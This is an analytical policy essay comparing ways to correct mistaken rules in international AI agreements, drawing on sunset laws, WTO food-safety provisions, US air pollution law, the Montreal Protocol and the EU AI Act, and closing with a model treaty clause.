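Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years. In 1976 Colorado became the first American state to pass a less drastic kind of sunset law, under which agencies and regulatory boards expire unless the legislature renews them after a review. About half the states soon followed. In Texas, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), an agency first evaluates itself. The staff of a sunset commission then analyse its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings.

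Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 sunset reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. The states let the board or law expire in 104 of these reviews, or 21%. But Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104, and it reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees. The other ten states let 25 out of 231 expire, or about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware held 48 reviews between them and let no board or law expire.

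Renewal can come with significant changes. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 review reports, a sample they describe as unscientific. Five boards or laws continued without significant changes, seven continued with significant changes or recommendations, two ended, and one decision was postponed. In Maryland, for instance, a review concluded that the state should keep regulating electrolysis, a method of hair removal, but that the profession had become too small to support its own board. The state abolished the board and gave its work to a committee of the nursing board.

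These counts can't show whether the reviewers ended the right boards and laws, because nobody knows how many of the 505 should have ended. Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. Most of the reviews also concerned agencies and licensing boards, and an AI testing requirement could attract far more lobbying than a board of electrologists.

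Baugus and Bose estimate that a single sunset review can also take from several hundred to several thousand hours of work. A Nevada study credited Texas's reviews with saving $27 for every dollar spent on them. Jonathan Waller, however, found no statistically significant difference in spending per person between states with and without sunset laws.

A more recent study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt uses data from 1963 to 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt writes that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a rise of about 27% in economic output per person within ten years. It is hard to believe that periodic reviews of state agencies had such a large effect. Quandt says that the average effect becomes meaningfully smaller when he leaves out states without a good match for comparison,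 and that the gains taper off after about five years. He is the research director of the Cicero Institute, which promotes the findings.

His explanation for why the gains faded is more plausible than their reported size. The first reviews cleared a backlog of useless programmes, but then agencies learned how to survive reviews and the process became routine. This suggests that the first expiry date in an AI agreement might do more good than later ones. He recommends that legislators vote on every renewal instead of allowing automatic extensions.

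Scholars also disagree about whether expiry dates lead to better-informed decisions. Gersen thinks temporary laws are better when legislators are likely to get their first attempt wrong, and permanent laws are better when they are likely to get it right. He recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks because each renewal lets legislators use what they have learned. Kysar (2011) replies that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

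An expiry date does not by itself produce evidence about whether a rule works. Ranchordás argues for temporary and experimental rules that regulators test and review systematically. A regulator could, for example, introduce a new duty a year early for a random half of the companies that use hiring software, then compare the two groups. This design works for thousands of employers but not for the handful of companies that train the most advanced models.

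People are also willing to spend less on a rule that will expire sooner. In a simple version of Gersen's calculation, someone gains *v* from a rule each year and values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's. A permanent rule is then worth *v*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*v* to them, while a rule that lasts five years and then disappears is worth only about 4.1*v*. An expiry date therefore weakens the incentive to lobby for keeping a mistaken rule, but also the incentive to invest in complying with a sound one.

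One argument for sunsets is that they make a rule easier to adopt, since opponents know they will get a second chance to defeat it. Underhill and Ayres tested this by asking 1,639 American adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses and health care for people on low incomes. They randomly assigned people to see a version with no sunset, a fixed expiry date, or an expiry that depended on an evaluation. The sunsets did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The respondents were members of the public surveyed in 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how governments would negotiate a treaty. Still, it is a reason not to assume that states would make stronger first pledges just because the pledges expire.

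### Provisional measures in food trade

The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, normally requires members to have scientific evidence for restricting imported food. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a country adopt a measure provisionally, based on the information it has, but the country must seek the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". A provision like this could have protected the American limits on lead in petrol until the data on their benefits arrived.

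Article 5.7 contains no expiry date. If the country never reviews the measure, it stays in place until another member challenges it and wins. Japan, for example, required exporters of apples and certain other fruits to test separately for each variety whether fumigation killed codling moths. The United States complained, and in 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Japan could not rely on Article 5.7. Japan had not looked for the information it needed, and it had not reviewed the requirement in the four years since the agreement took effect. The Appellate Body added that a reasonable period for review depends on the case, including how hard it is to get the missing information.

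Provisional measures can last a long time. In 2003 the European Union provisionally banned five growth hormones in cattle while it sought more complete evidence, and the ban was still in place two decades later. In 2008 the Appellate Body held that new studies can make the evidence insufficient again even when international standards exist, but it did not decide whether the ban met the conditions of Article 5.7. A fixed expiry date would have forced an earlier decision, though perhaps before anyone had done the necessary research.

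### Showing that two measures are equivalent

Article 4 of the SPS Agreement covers substitution. An importing country must accept an exporting country's food safety measures as equivalent, even if they differ from its own, when the exporting country objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importing country's chosen level of protection. The exporting country must allow inspections and tests on request. Because the measures have to match the importing country's level of protection rather than its methods, the importing country must be able to state what level it is trying to achieve.

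Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country requires cheesemakers to pasteurise their milk. Its raw milk contains 1,000 harmful bacteria per litre, and pasteurisation kills 99.999% of them, which leaves 0.01. An exporting country doesn't pasteurise, but its farms are cleaner, so its raw milk contains only 10 per litre. Ageing the cheese kills 99.9% of those, which also leaves 0.01. On this measure, cleaner farms and ageing together are equivalent to pasteurisation.

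Now suppose that hygiene fails in one batch in a hundred, and the milk in that batch contains 1,000 bacteria per litre. Ageing then leaves 1 bacterium per litre, a hundred times the usual level, while pasteurisation would still have left 0.01. The average across all batches is about 0.02, twice the level with pasteurisation, and the worst batch is far more dangerous. Whether the methods are equivalent depends on whether the importing country compares typical batches, averages or worst cases.

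### American air pollution law

Section 193 of the US Clean Air Act protects old pollution controls while leaving some room for new ones. In areas that violate an air quality standard, a state may modify a control that dates from before 15 November 1990 only if the change ensures "equivalent or greater emission reductions" of the same pollutant. To drop a rule that prevents ten tonnes of soot a day, the state needs another rule that prevents at least as much soot. A larger cut in carbon monoxide doesn't count, even if it would do more for people's health.

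A results-based test like this one makes ineffective rules easy to replace. If a control prevents no pollution, a state could in principle replace it with almost anything, because there is no reduction to match. This works only if regulators measure what the rule has actually achieved. If they use the reductions it was expected to produce, the state has to match reductions that never happened.

Section 172(e) applies when the EPA relaxes a national air quality standard. Areas that have not met the old standard must then have controls "not less stringent" than before. The provision became important when the EPA replaced its ozone standard of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour, with a 1997 standard of 0.08, averaged over eight hours. The EPA considered the new standard stricter overall, but because the averaging periods differ, a day can exceed the old limit and still meet the new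 one. For example, if ozone is at 0.13 for one hour and 0.07 for the next seven, the eight-hour average is 0.0775.

In 2004 the EPA decided to revoke the one-hour standard and release areas from some of its controls. The agency accepted that the principle of section 172(e) applied, since it would be odd for Congress to protect old controls when a standard was weakened but not when it was strengthened. In December 2006, in *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency had still released areas from too many controls. Those that had to stay included permit requirements for new factories and fees on large polluters in the most polluted areas if those areas missed their deadline.

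The ruling shows that a ratchet on individual measures can outlast the goal those measures served. An area working towards a newer and generally stricter standard could still have to keep controls designed for the old one. This protects people from a regulator that announces an ambitious new goal and drops the controls that were reducing pollution, but it also preserves old controls that no longer make sense under the new standard.

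A substitute measure can be "not less stringent" without being identical to the original. The air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area later proposed an alternative to the fees, which would count money spent on local programmes to reduce pollution against what large polluters would have owed. The EPA approved this in 2012, and another appeals court upheld the approval in 2015. The two measures are equal in dollars but may not reduce pollution equally, because a fee gives a factory a reason to cut its own emissions, whereas a programme that pays for cleaner trucks does not.

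### Refrigerants that spared the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has an unusually exact formula for substitution. It gives each chemical an ozone depletion potential, the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer relative to a tonne of the refrigerant CFC-11. Governments multiply the amount of each chemical by its potential and limit the total for a group of chemicals. CFC-113 has a potential of 0.8, so a country can replace 80 tonnes of CFC-11 with 100 tonnes of CFC-113 without changing its total.

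Many manufacturers of refrigerators and car air conditioners switched from CFC-12 to HFC-134a, one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs have an ozone depletion potential of essentially zero, so each replacement counted as a complete success. But a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,430 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. Cihon and colleagues point out that the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs despite their strong warming effect, and they blame the lack of a central authority over environmental treaties. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to limit HFCs according to how much they warm the climate. Most countries have to cut them by 80% or more over several decades.

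Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a was better for both the ozone layer and the climate, since CFC-12 warms the climate several times as much, tonne for tonne. But HFC use kept growing as more people bought air conditioners, and the formula gave manufacturers no reason to look for substitutes that also spared the climate. Governments corrected this by adding limits, which a ratchet would have allowed.

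A regulator could guard against such surprises by requiring a substitute to match the old measure in every respect that matters, but it can't test for harms that nobody has thought of yet. Each additional test also makes substitution harder. If a new measure has a 50% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has about a 3% chance of passing them all.

### The compute threshold in EU law

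EU law on AI already contains provisions of both kinds, although none is part of an international ratchet. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

The provision lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold without proving that the old number was a mistake. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is much quicker than passing new legislation. But the threshold has no expiry date, and the words "when necessary" let the Commission decide when to act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets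 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still has the original figure.

Only the Commission's power to change the threshold can expire. Article 97 grants that power for five years from August 2024 and extends it automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If either did, the current threshold would remain in force, and correcting it would be harder because only a new law could change it. An international ratchet would also limit the Commission's power, since the Commission could still use Article 51(3) to lower the threshold but not to raise it.

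Article 7(3) of the Act is closer to the justified relaxations in American water law. It lets the Commission remove a use of AI from the list of high-risk uses if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not reduce the overall level of protection, a condition that Article 51(3) lacks.

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must also evaluate the whole Act and propose amendments where appropriate. If it proposes nothing, or legislators can't agree, the law continues, so the burden stays on those who want a change. The wording of another review, due by August 2028, is mainly about additions, since the Commission must assess whether to extend the categories of high-risk use or add new ones. In July 2026, three years before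 the first full evaluation was due, the Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties without amending Article 112. Governments under pressure to change a rule may not wait for the scheduled review.

### Equivalence in EU law

The European Union added an equivalence clause to the AI Act in the Omnibus. Many products that contain AI, such as medical devices, already have to meet their own safety laws. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties for such a product if the product's own safety law gives at least equivalent protection and the change does not reduce the Act's overall protection. The Council of the European Union (2026) said in a draft that the clause was meant to avoid duplication and make compliance easier while preserving that overall protection.

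The clause refers to the protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", and another law can match the AI Act on one of these but not on another. For example, a law on medical devices might require manufacturers to manage risks to patients as thoroughly as the AI Act does, but cover less fully whether a diagnostic system works equally well for patients of different ethnic groups. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit, and its decisions will show how it compares such laws.

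For cybersecurity, legislators made the comparison themselves. A high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act automatically counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This gives companies a clear answer, but legislators have to amend the law if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

Developers of the most capable models can also substitute one measure for another. They may follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, or show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, lists security measures, for example to stop outsiders or employees from stealing a model, but a company may use alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The chapter also recognises more efficient methods that a company can show to be at least as safe, and suggests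 that others consider adopting them.

Allowing equivalent measures lets a company replace an outdated security measure without waiting for anyone to revise the code. It is hard to show that the replacement is as good, because the risk that a spy steals a model can't be measured in a physical unit, as soot emissions can. A company could count how many simulated attacks each measure stops, but the result would depend on which attacks it chose to simulate.

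## How the escape valves would handle mistaken AI commitments

A state needs an escape valve only for changes that the ratchet forbids, so its need for one depends on what the ratchet holds fixed. An AI agreement could fix a specific measure, such as a licence requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It could fix a level of protection, such as keeping the risk of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack no higher than it is today. Or it could fix only a duty to keep testing models, reporting incidents and reviewing the rules, and leave the state free to change the rules themselves.

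### Measures, protection and procedures

If the ratchet fixes a named measure, a state can correct a mistake only by adding to its rules, but other states can spot a relaxation by comparing legal texts. Checking whether developers obey those rules is much harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how one country could confirm that another's data centres are staying within a limit on training. They expect this to be difficult because a developer can spread training across many small sites, and inspectors who want to re-run part of the declared work need a data centre that both countries trust.

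Fixing a level of protection leaves more room for correction, but AI regulators have no equivalent of a water quality standard to compare measures against. Tests of what models can do are the nearest thing, but Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors must know they are testing the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. They note that the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

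If a state pledges only to test, report and review, it can correct almost any mistaken rule. Other states can easily see whether it has filed a report, but not whether the report is honest. The drawback is that the state can also abolish a sound licensing scheme, report that it has done so, and still keep its pledge.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal that would suit this kind of ratchet. Developers would have to register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested each one and what they know about its risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. The original proposal set the threshold for registration just above the largest model of 2023. Hadfield expected the threshold to change because it was meant to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, not the point at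 which models become dangerous. As governments learned more about models of that size, the threshold would presumably rise. A ratchet would allow that increase if it applied to the duty to register frontier models rather than to the number.

An agreement can combine these approaches by using a plain ratchet for testing and reporting and an escape valve for licences and limits. The reports would then supply much of the evidence a state needs to use the valve.

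### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes another way to separate goals from methods. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate at which a bank's AI system approves fraudulent transactions. It would license private regulators, and every bank would have to hire one. A regulator might write rules and inspect its clients, or build software that continually samples their transactions. The government would audit the regulators against the required outcome, and the regulators would compete to achieve it at lower cost.

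If a state pledged only the outcome, its private regulators could drop a useless test overnight without changing the pledge, because the test would never have been in the agreement. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to work in several countries at once, and governments could agree to recognise one another's tests. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that their model would suit every circumstance.

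It would work badly for catastrophic risks, because a government can't count disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose five developers hire the same private regulator, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one in three years is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. If the regulator made them ten times safer, the chance would be 98.5%. The government would therefore learn very little from a clean record about which kind of regulator it had licensed.

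Companies might also choose the most lenient regulator. Government audits are supposed to prevent this, but they depend on measuring the outcome. Clark works for the AI developer Anthropic, which could be one of the companies choosing a regulator. And a state can pledge the wrong outcome, in which case it still needs an escape valve.

### Three procedures for changing a rule

The four cases below assume that a ratchet applies to each named measure, because states most need an escape valve under that kind of ratchet. They also assume an independent technical panel, which no AI agreement has yet. The procedures and figures are invented.

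| | Justified retrogression | Sunset-and-replace | Equivalent substitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | The panel | The state | The panel |
| Who has the burden of proof? | The state | Nobody, but the state must explain its new rule publicly | The state |
| What evidence counts? | How the rule has performed, and what would happen without it | Whatever the state finds persuasive | How the old and new measures compare |
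| How long does it take? | 90 days from the application | Up to three years, until the rule expires | 90 days from the application |
| What applies meanwhile? | The old rule | The old rule, until the state adopts a successor | The old rule, alongside a trial of the new one |

The sunset clause here exempts the new rule from comparison with the expired one.

### A compute threshold that no longer tracks capability

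A state licenses every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Last year developers released 200 large models, 40 of them above the threshold. Thorough testing found dangerous abilities in nine of the 200, but only three of those nine had needed a licence. The state wants to screen all 200 with a short test and license the models that fail. In a trial, 30 models fail the test, including eight of the nine dangerous ones.

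Equivalent substitution fits this case well. Licences would fall from 40 to 30, but they would cover eight dangerous models instead of three. If the one dangerous model that the screening test misses is among the three that the threshold caught, a panel that compared totals would approve the change, but a panel that insisted on keeping every existing protection would reject it. The state could satisfy both by keeping the threshold for the very largest models.

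Under justified retrogression, the state can easily show that the threshold misses most dangerous models. But that is also an argument for lowering the threshold, so the state has to show what would happen without the threshold, and will probably present the same trial. The panel could still get this case wrong if it accepted only new information, as American water law often requires. Negotiators already know that better algorithms will weaken compute thresholds, so opponents could argue that the state had presented nothing new. It would be safer for the panel to ask how the rule has performed, whether or not anyone predicted the result.

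The sunset clause also allows the change, but it might not do so for three years. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would fall roughly thirtyfold in three years, so many dangerous models could escape the licence before the rule expired.

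A screening test also can't replace every compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents capability limits as preferable but uses compute limits because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A test can be the basis for allowing or blocking a model's release, but it comes too late to determine whether training may start.

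### A required evaluation that has stopped measuring what it should

A state has pledged that developers will test every new model on the same 500 questions about dangerous biology, and will add expensive security for any model that scores above 70%. The questions have since leaked into training data. Every new model now scores between 85% and 90%, so the pledge requires the extra security for all of them. These models score between 30% and 80% on new questions of equal difficulty.

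The panel should approve this application quickly under justified retrogression, because the state only has to show that the test no longer distinguishes between models. The change is a real relaxation, since models that do badly on the new questions would lose their extra security.

Equivalent substitution should also work, but the panel has to choose what to compare the new test with. Comparing it with the leaked test could let a weak replacement through, because almost any test is as good as a broken one. Comparing it with the old test as it was before the leak would be fairer, though perhaps nobody recorded how well it worked then. The panel could instead require the new test to predict how models perform on tasks that the state and the developers have not seen.

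The new questions must stay secret, or the same thing will happen again. The panel can examine them but the public can't, so outsiders would find it harder to object to a bad replacement. Under the sunset clause, developers might have to keep using the leaked questions for three years.

### A costly licence for systems found to be low-risk

A state licenses AI systems that control farm irrigation. It has issued 400 licences in three years, at a cost of $50,000 each, or $20 million in total. The reviews found two minor faults, and no licensed system has caused serious harm. The state wants to abolish the licence.

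This evidence is weaker than it looks. Developers may have built safer systems because they knew a review was coming. Even if the licence made no difference, finding no serious harm in 400 systems is statistically compatible with a serious-harm rate of up to about 0.75%. The state could make a better case by exempting a random half of new systems for a year, or by comparing its record with that of a country that doesn't license them. But exempting systems would relax the rule, so the agreement would have to permit such trials.

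With that evidence, justified retrogression gives the right answer. The panel could also approve part of the request, for instance by abolishing the licence but still requiring developers to report faults.

Equivalent substitution gives the wrong result in this case. Licensing did uncover two minor faults, so the state must replace it with something that would also uncover them, although nobody thinks finding them was worth $20 million. A sunset-and-replace clause has a milder form of the same problem, because the state must adopt a successor even if no rule is needed, but a one-page notification would be enough.

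### A sound safeguard that a rival lacks

A state requires developers to make their models refuse to help with biological weapons. The safeguard works well, but a rival state has no such rule, and domestic developers say they are losing customers. The government tells the panel that the safeguard is pointless because anyone who wants such help will use a foreign model.

The argument is partly true. Suppose 100 people would seek help of this kind, and 60 could use a foreign model just as easily. The safeguard would still stop the other 40. A panel that applied justified retrogression properly would reject the application, because lost sales are not evidence that the rule has failed.

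If the foreign model were free to download and all 100 could use it, the safeguard would prevent almost nothing, so it would count as a mistaken rule. The panel might then have to approve the change. But the rival could later use that decision to resist adopting a safeguard, and two states that both had safeguards could each cite the other's relaxation to justify its own. The panel could prevent this by refusing to hear any arguments about rivals, but it would then keep some useless safeguards.

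The sunset clause produces the wrong result because the government can wait for the rule to expire and then replace it with a duty to print a warning. Requiring the panel to approve the replacement would prevent that, but the sunset clause would then amount to justified retrogression on a fixed date.

Equivalent substitution should block replacing the safeguard with a warning, since no warning protects as well. The government might have more success proposing a cheap filter that stops every request in a published list but fails when people rephrase them. The panel would have to test the filter with its own requests to discover this weakness.

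| Commitment | Justified retrogression | Sunset-and-replace | Equivalent substitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated compute threshold | Allows the change, unless only new information counts | Allows it, after up to three years | Allows it, unless the panel insists on losing no existing protection |
| Evaluation that no longer works | Allows the change | Allows it, after up to three years | Allows it, but might also allow a weak replacement |
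| Costly licence for low-risk systems | Allows the change, probably after a pilot | Allows it, but the state must adopt some successor | **Wrongly blocks** repeal without a replacement |
| Sound safeguard that a rival lacks | Blocks the change | **Wrongly allows** it | Blocks it, unless the government chooses the test |

Justified retrogression does best here, but it relies most on the panel's judgement, and the panel has clearer evidence in these examples than it would usually have.

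### How existing texts provide for change

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has no ratchet, but it contains something close to a self-set commitment. Each party must address the risks of private companies' AI activities and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to those activities or by other appropriate measures. A party may amend its declaration at any time, and the new one can be less demanding than the old, as long as it doesn't limit the party's other human rights obligations. A government can therefore correct a mistaken approach, or weaken a sound one, by notifying the Secretary General.

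The convention itself is much harder to change, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. This matters less than it would in a treaty with many numerical limits. The convention requires measures to reflect the severity and likelihood of harm, so a state can usually revise its national rules without an amendment.

The superintelligence draft does contain numbers. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an example of what states could agree. It provides for changes at three speeds:

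- **Urgent changes.** The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.
- **Technical changes.** The technical body can revise thresholds and definitions, using tests of recent models, but any member of the executive council can veto the revision.
- **Amendments.** Changes to the main text need the agreement of every member of the executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China. Other parties can only make recommendations.

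If the head of the technical body hastily tightens a threshold and the change proves foolish, it lapses after 30 days unless the council acts, whereas a ratchet would make it the new minimum. Article III of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also allows urgent changes to thresholds.

The technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the strict limit. That could correct an over-broad licence without changing the general rule. But either the United States or China could veto the exemption without giving evidence that it was dangerous.

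*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. The paper also acknowledges that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little benefit, which the consensus requirement would then make hard to remove. As a more flexible model, it cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments.

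*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium on dangerous AI development that would restrict the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers are confident that developers can build and deploy them safely. Confidence is a natural condition for lifting a ban, but negotiators would still have to decide whose confidence counts and what evidence it should be based on.

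### A model clause

The following clause is only an illustration. It combines justified retrogression with equivalent substitution, and uses automatic expiry only for emergencies.

> 1. A Party may relax or replace a measure only under this Article.
> 2. The Review Panel shall approve a change if the Party shows that the measure (a) does not reduce the risk it targets, (b) imposes burdens that its benefits do not justify, or (c) will be replaced by one that protects at least as well.
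> 3. The Panel shall reject any change that would materially increase the risk of serious harm. Another State's lack of a similar measure is not enough to justify a change.
> 4. The Panel shall decide within 90 days. The measure applies in the meantime. If the Panel misses this deadline, the change takes effect provisionally, unless Annex A lists the measure as a protection against catastrophe.
> 5. A Party may suspend a measure immediately if complying with it creates an urgent danger. The suspension ends after 30 days unless the Panel extends it. The Party may not suspend the measure again on the same grounds.
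> 6. Each Party shall continue to test advanced AI models, report serious incidents and publish the results of its reviews. It may change how it does so, but may not stop.

Paragraph 5 would let a state halt a required cybersecurity test that had allowed a model to break into real systems. Paragraph 2 would cover the compute threshold, the leaked questions and the irrigation licence, and paragraph 3 would protect the biological safeguard. The word "materially" gives the panel wide discretion, but a clause that banned any increase in risk would block the repeal of almost every rule that has any effect.

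### Captured reviewers and secret evidence

Every valve that separates corrections from backsliding depends on reviewers, whom AI companies may influence. Reuel and Undheim observe that industry holds most of the expertise on advanced AI and has its own interests. Reviewers would often have worked for a developer or hope to work for one later. The agreement could give them fixed terms, restrict their later employment and require them to publish their reasons, but that would only reduce the problem.

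Replacing the panel with a vote of governments would introduce a different bias, because a government might vote to keep a rule that slows down a rival. But expert bodies face political pressure too. Ho and colleagues propose an international commission to assess AI risks, modelled partly on the climate panel, and they expect it to struggle with politicisation and a shortage of research. They also propose a separate organisation to set standards. An agreement might likewise separate the people who review a rule from those who wrote it, since regulators rarely like to report that their own rule failed.

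Much of the evidence would be secret. Hadfield points out that only people who work for developers, and are bound to secrecy, know the answers to some important questions about AI risk. A panel could examine some secrets without seeing them directly. Scher and Thiergart describe secure computing environments that run only code both sides have approved and reveal the result but not the model. They doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government, though they think physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. They also expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective.

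A state that refuses to share its evidence stays bound by the rule, because it has the burden of proof. This gives governments a reason to disclose evidence, but mistaken rules would last longest where governments are most secretive. The Council of Europe's convention largely avoids the problem by excluding national defence and letting parties exempt activities that protect their national security.

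### Whether reviews can keep up with AI

Ninety days is a long time for a developer waiting for a model to be licensed, and gathering the evidence could take far longer. More frequent reviews would help. The superintelligence draft calls for a review conference every three years, and its drafters think that interval may have to be shorter. The laboratory finding that frequent small decisions help people build trust also supports more frequent reviews.

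However, each review could also remove a sound rule. Suppose a review has a 50% chance of removing a mistaken rule and a 5% chance of removing a sound one. With a review every three years, a mistaken rule lasts six years on average, and a sound rule has a 19% chance of being removed within 12 years. With annual reviews, the mistaken rule lasts two years on average, but the sound rule's chance of being removed within 12 years rises to 46%.

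A state could avoid some of these losses by reopening a rule only when something relevant has changed. Reuel and Undheim suggest writing down in advance the criteria that should trigger a review of a compute threshold. For a test of models, the trigger might be a large gap between scores on published and unpublished questions. Companies could try to set off a trigger on purpose, so it should only start a review, not determine the result.

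Emergency suspension deals with the most urgent cases. A government could abuse it by declaring an emergency whenever a rule became inconvenient, but it would gain only 30 days and would have to defend its claim soon afterwards.

### Easy valves and strict valves

A panel that approves nearly everything makes the ratchet useless, while one that approves almost nothing leaves mistaken rules locked in. No level of strictness avoids both errors, but a better procedure can reduce one without increasing the other by as much.

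Suppose a single panel approves 90% of applications to drop mistaken rules and 20% of those to drop sound ones, a ratio of 4.5. In the earlier two-period example, a valve beat a plain ratchet if this ratio exceeded 1.5 for a moderate danger or 15 for a severe one. The single panel is therefore good enough only for the moderate danger. If two panels had to approve each application, and their errors were independent, they would approve 81% of applications to drop mistaken rules but only 4% of those to drop sound ones. The ratio would be about 20, which is enough for the severe danger as well.

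This is a reason to require one approval for an irrigation licence and two for a biological safeguard. But the panels' errors would not be independent if both relied on data from the same company, and a second panel would add delay.

A strict escape valve also gives governments more reason to leave the agreement. A party can leave the Council of Europe's convention about three months after giving notice, so a strict valve there could not keep an unwilling government in for long. The superintelligence draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Those terms would make a government more likely to stay, and give it more reason to insist on a workable valve before signing.
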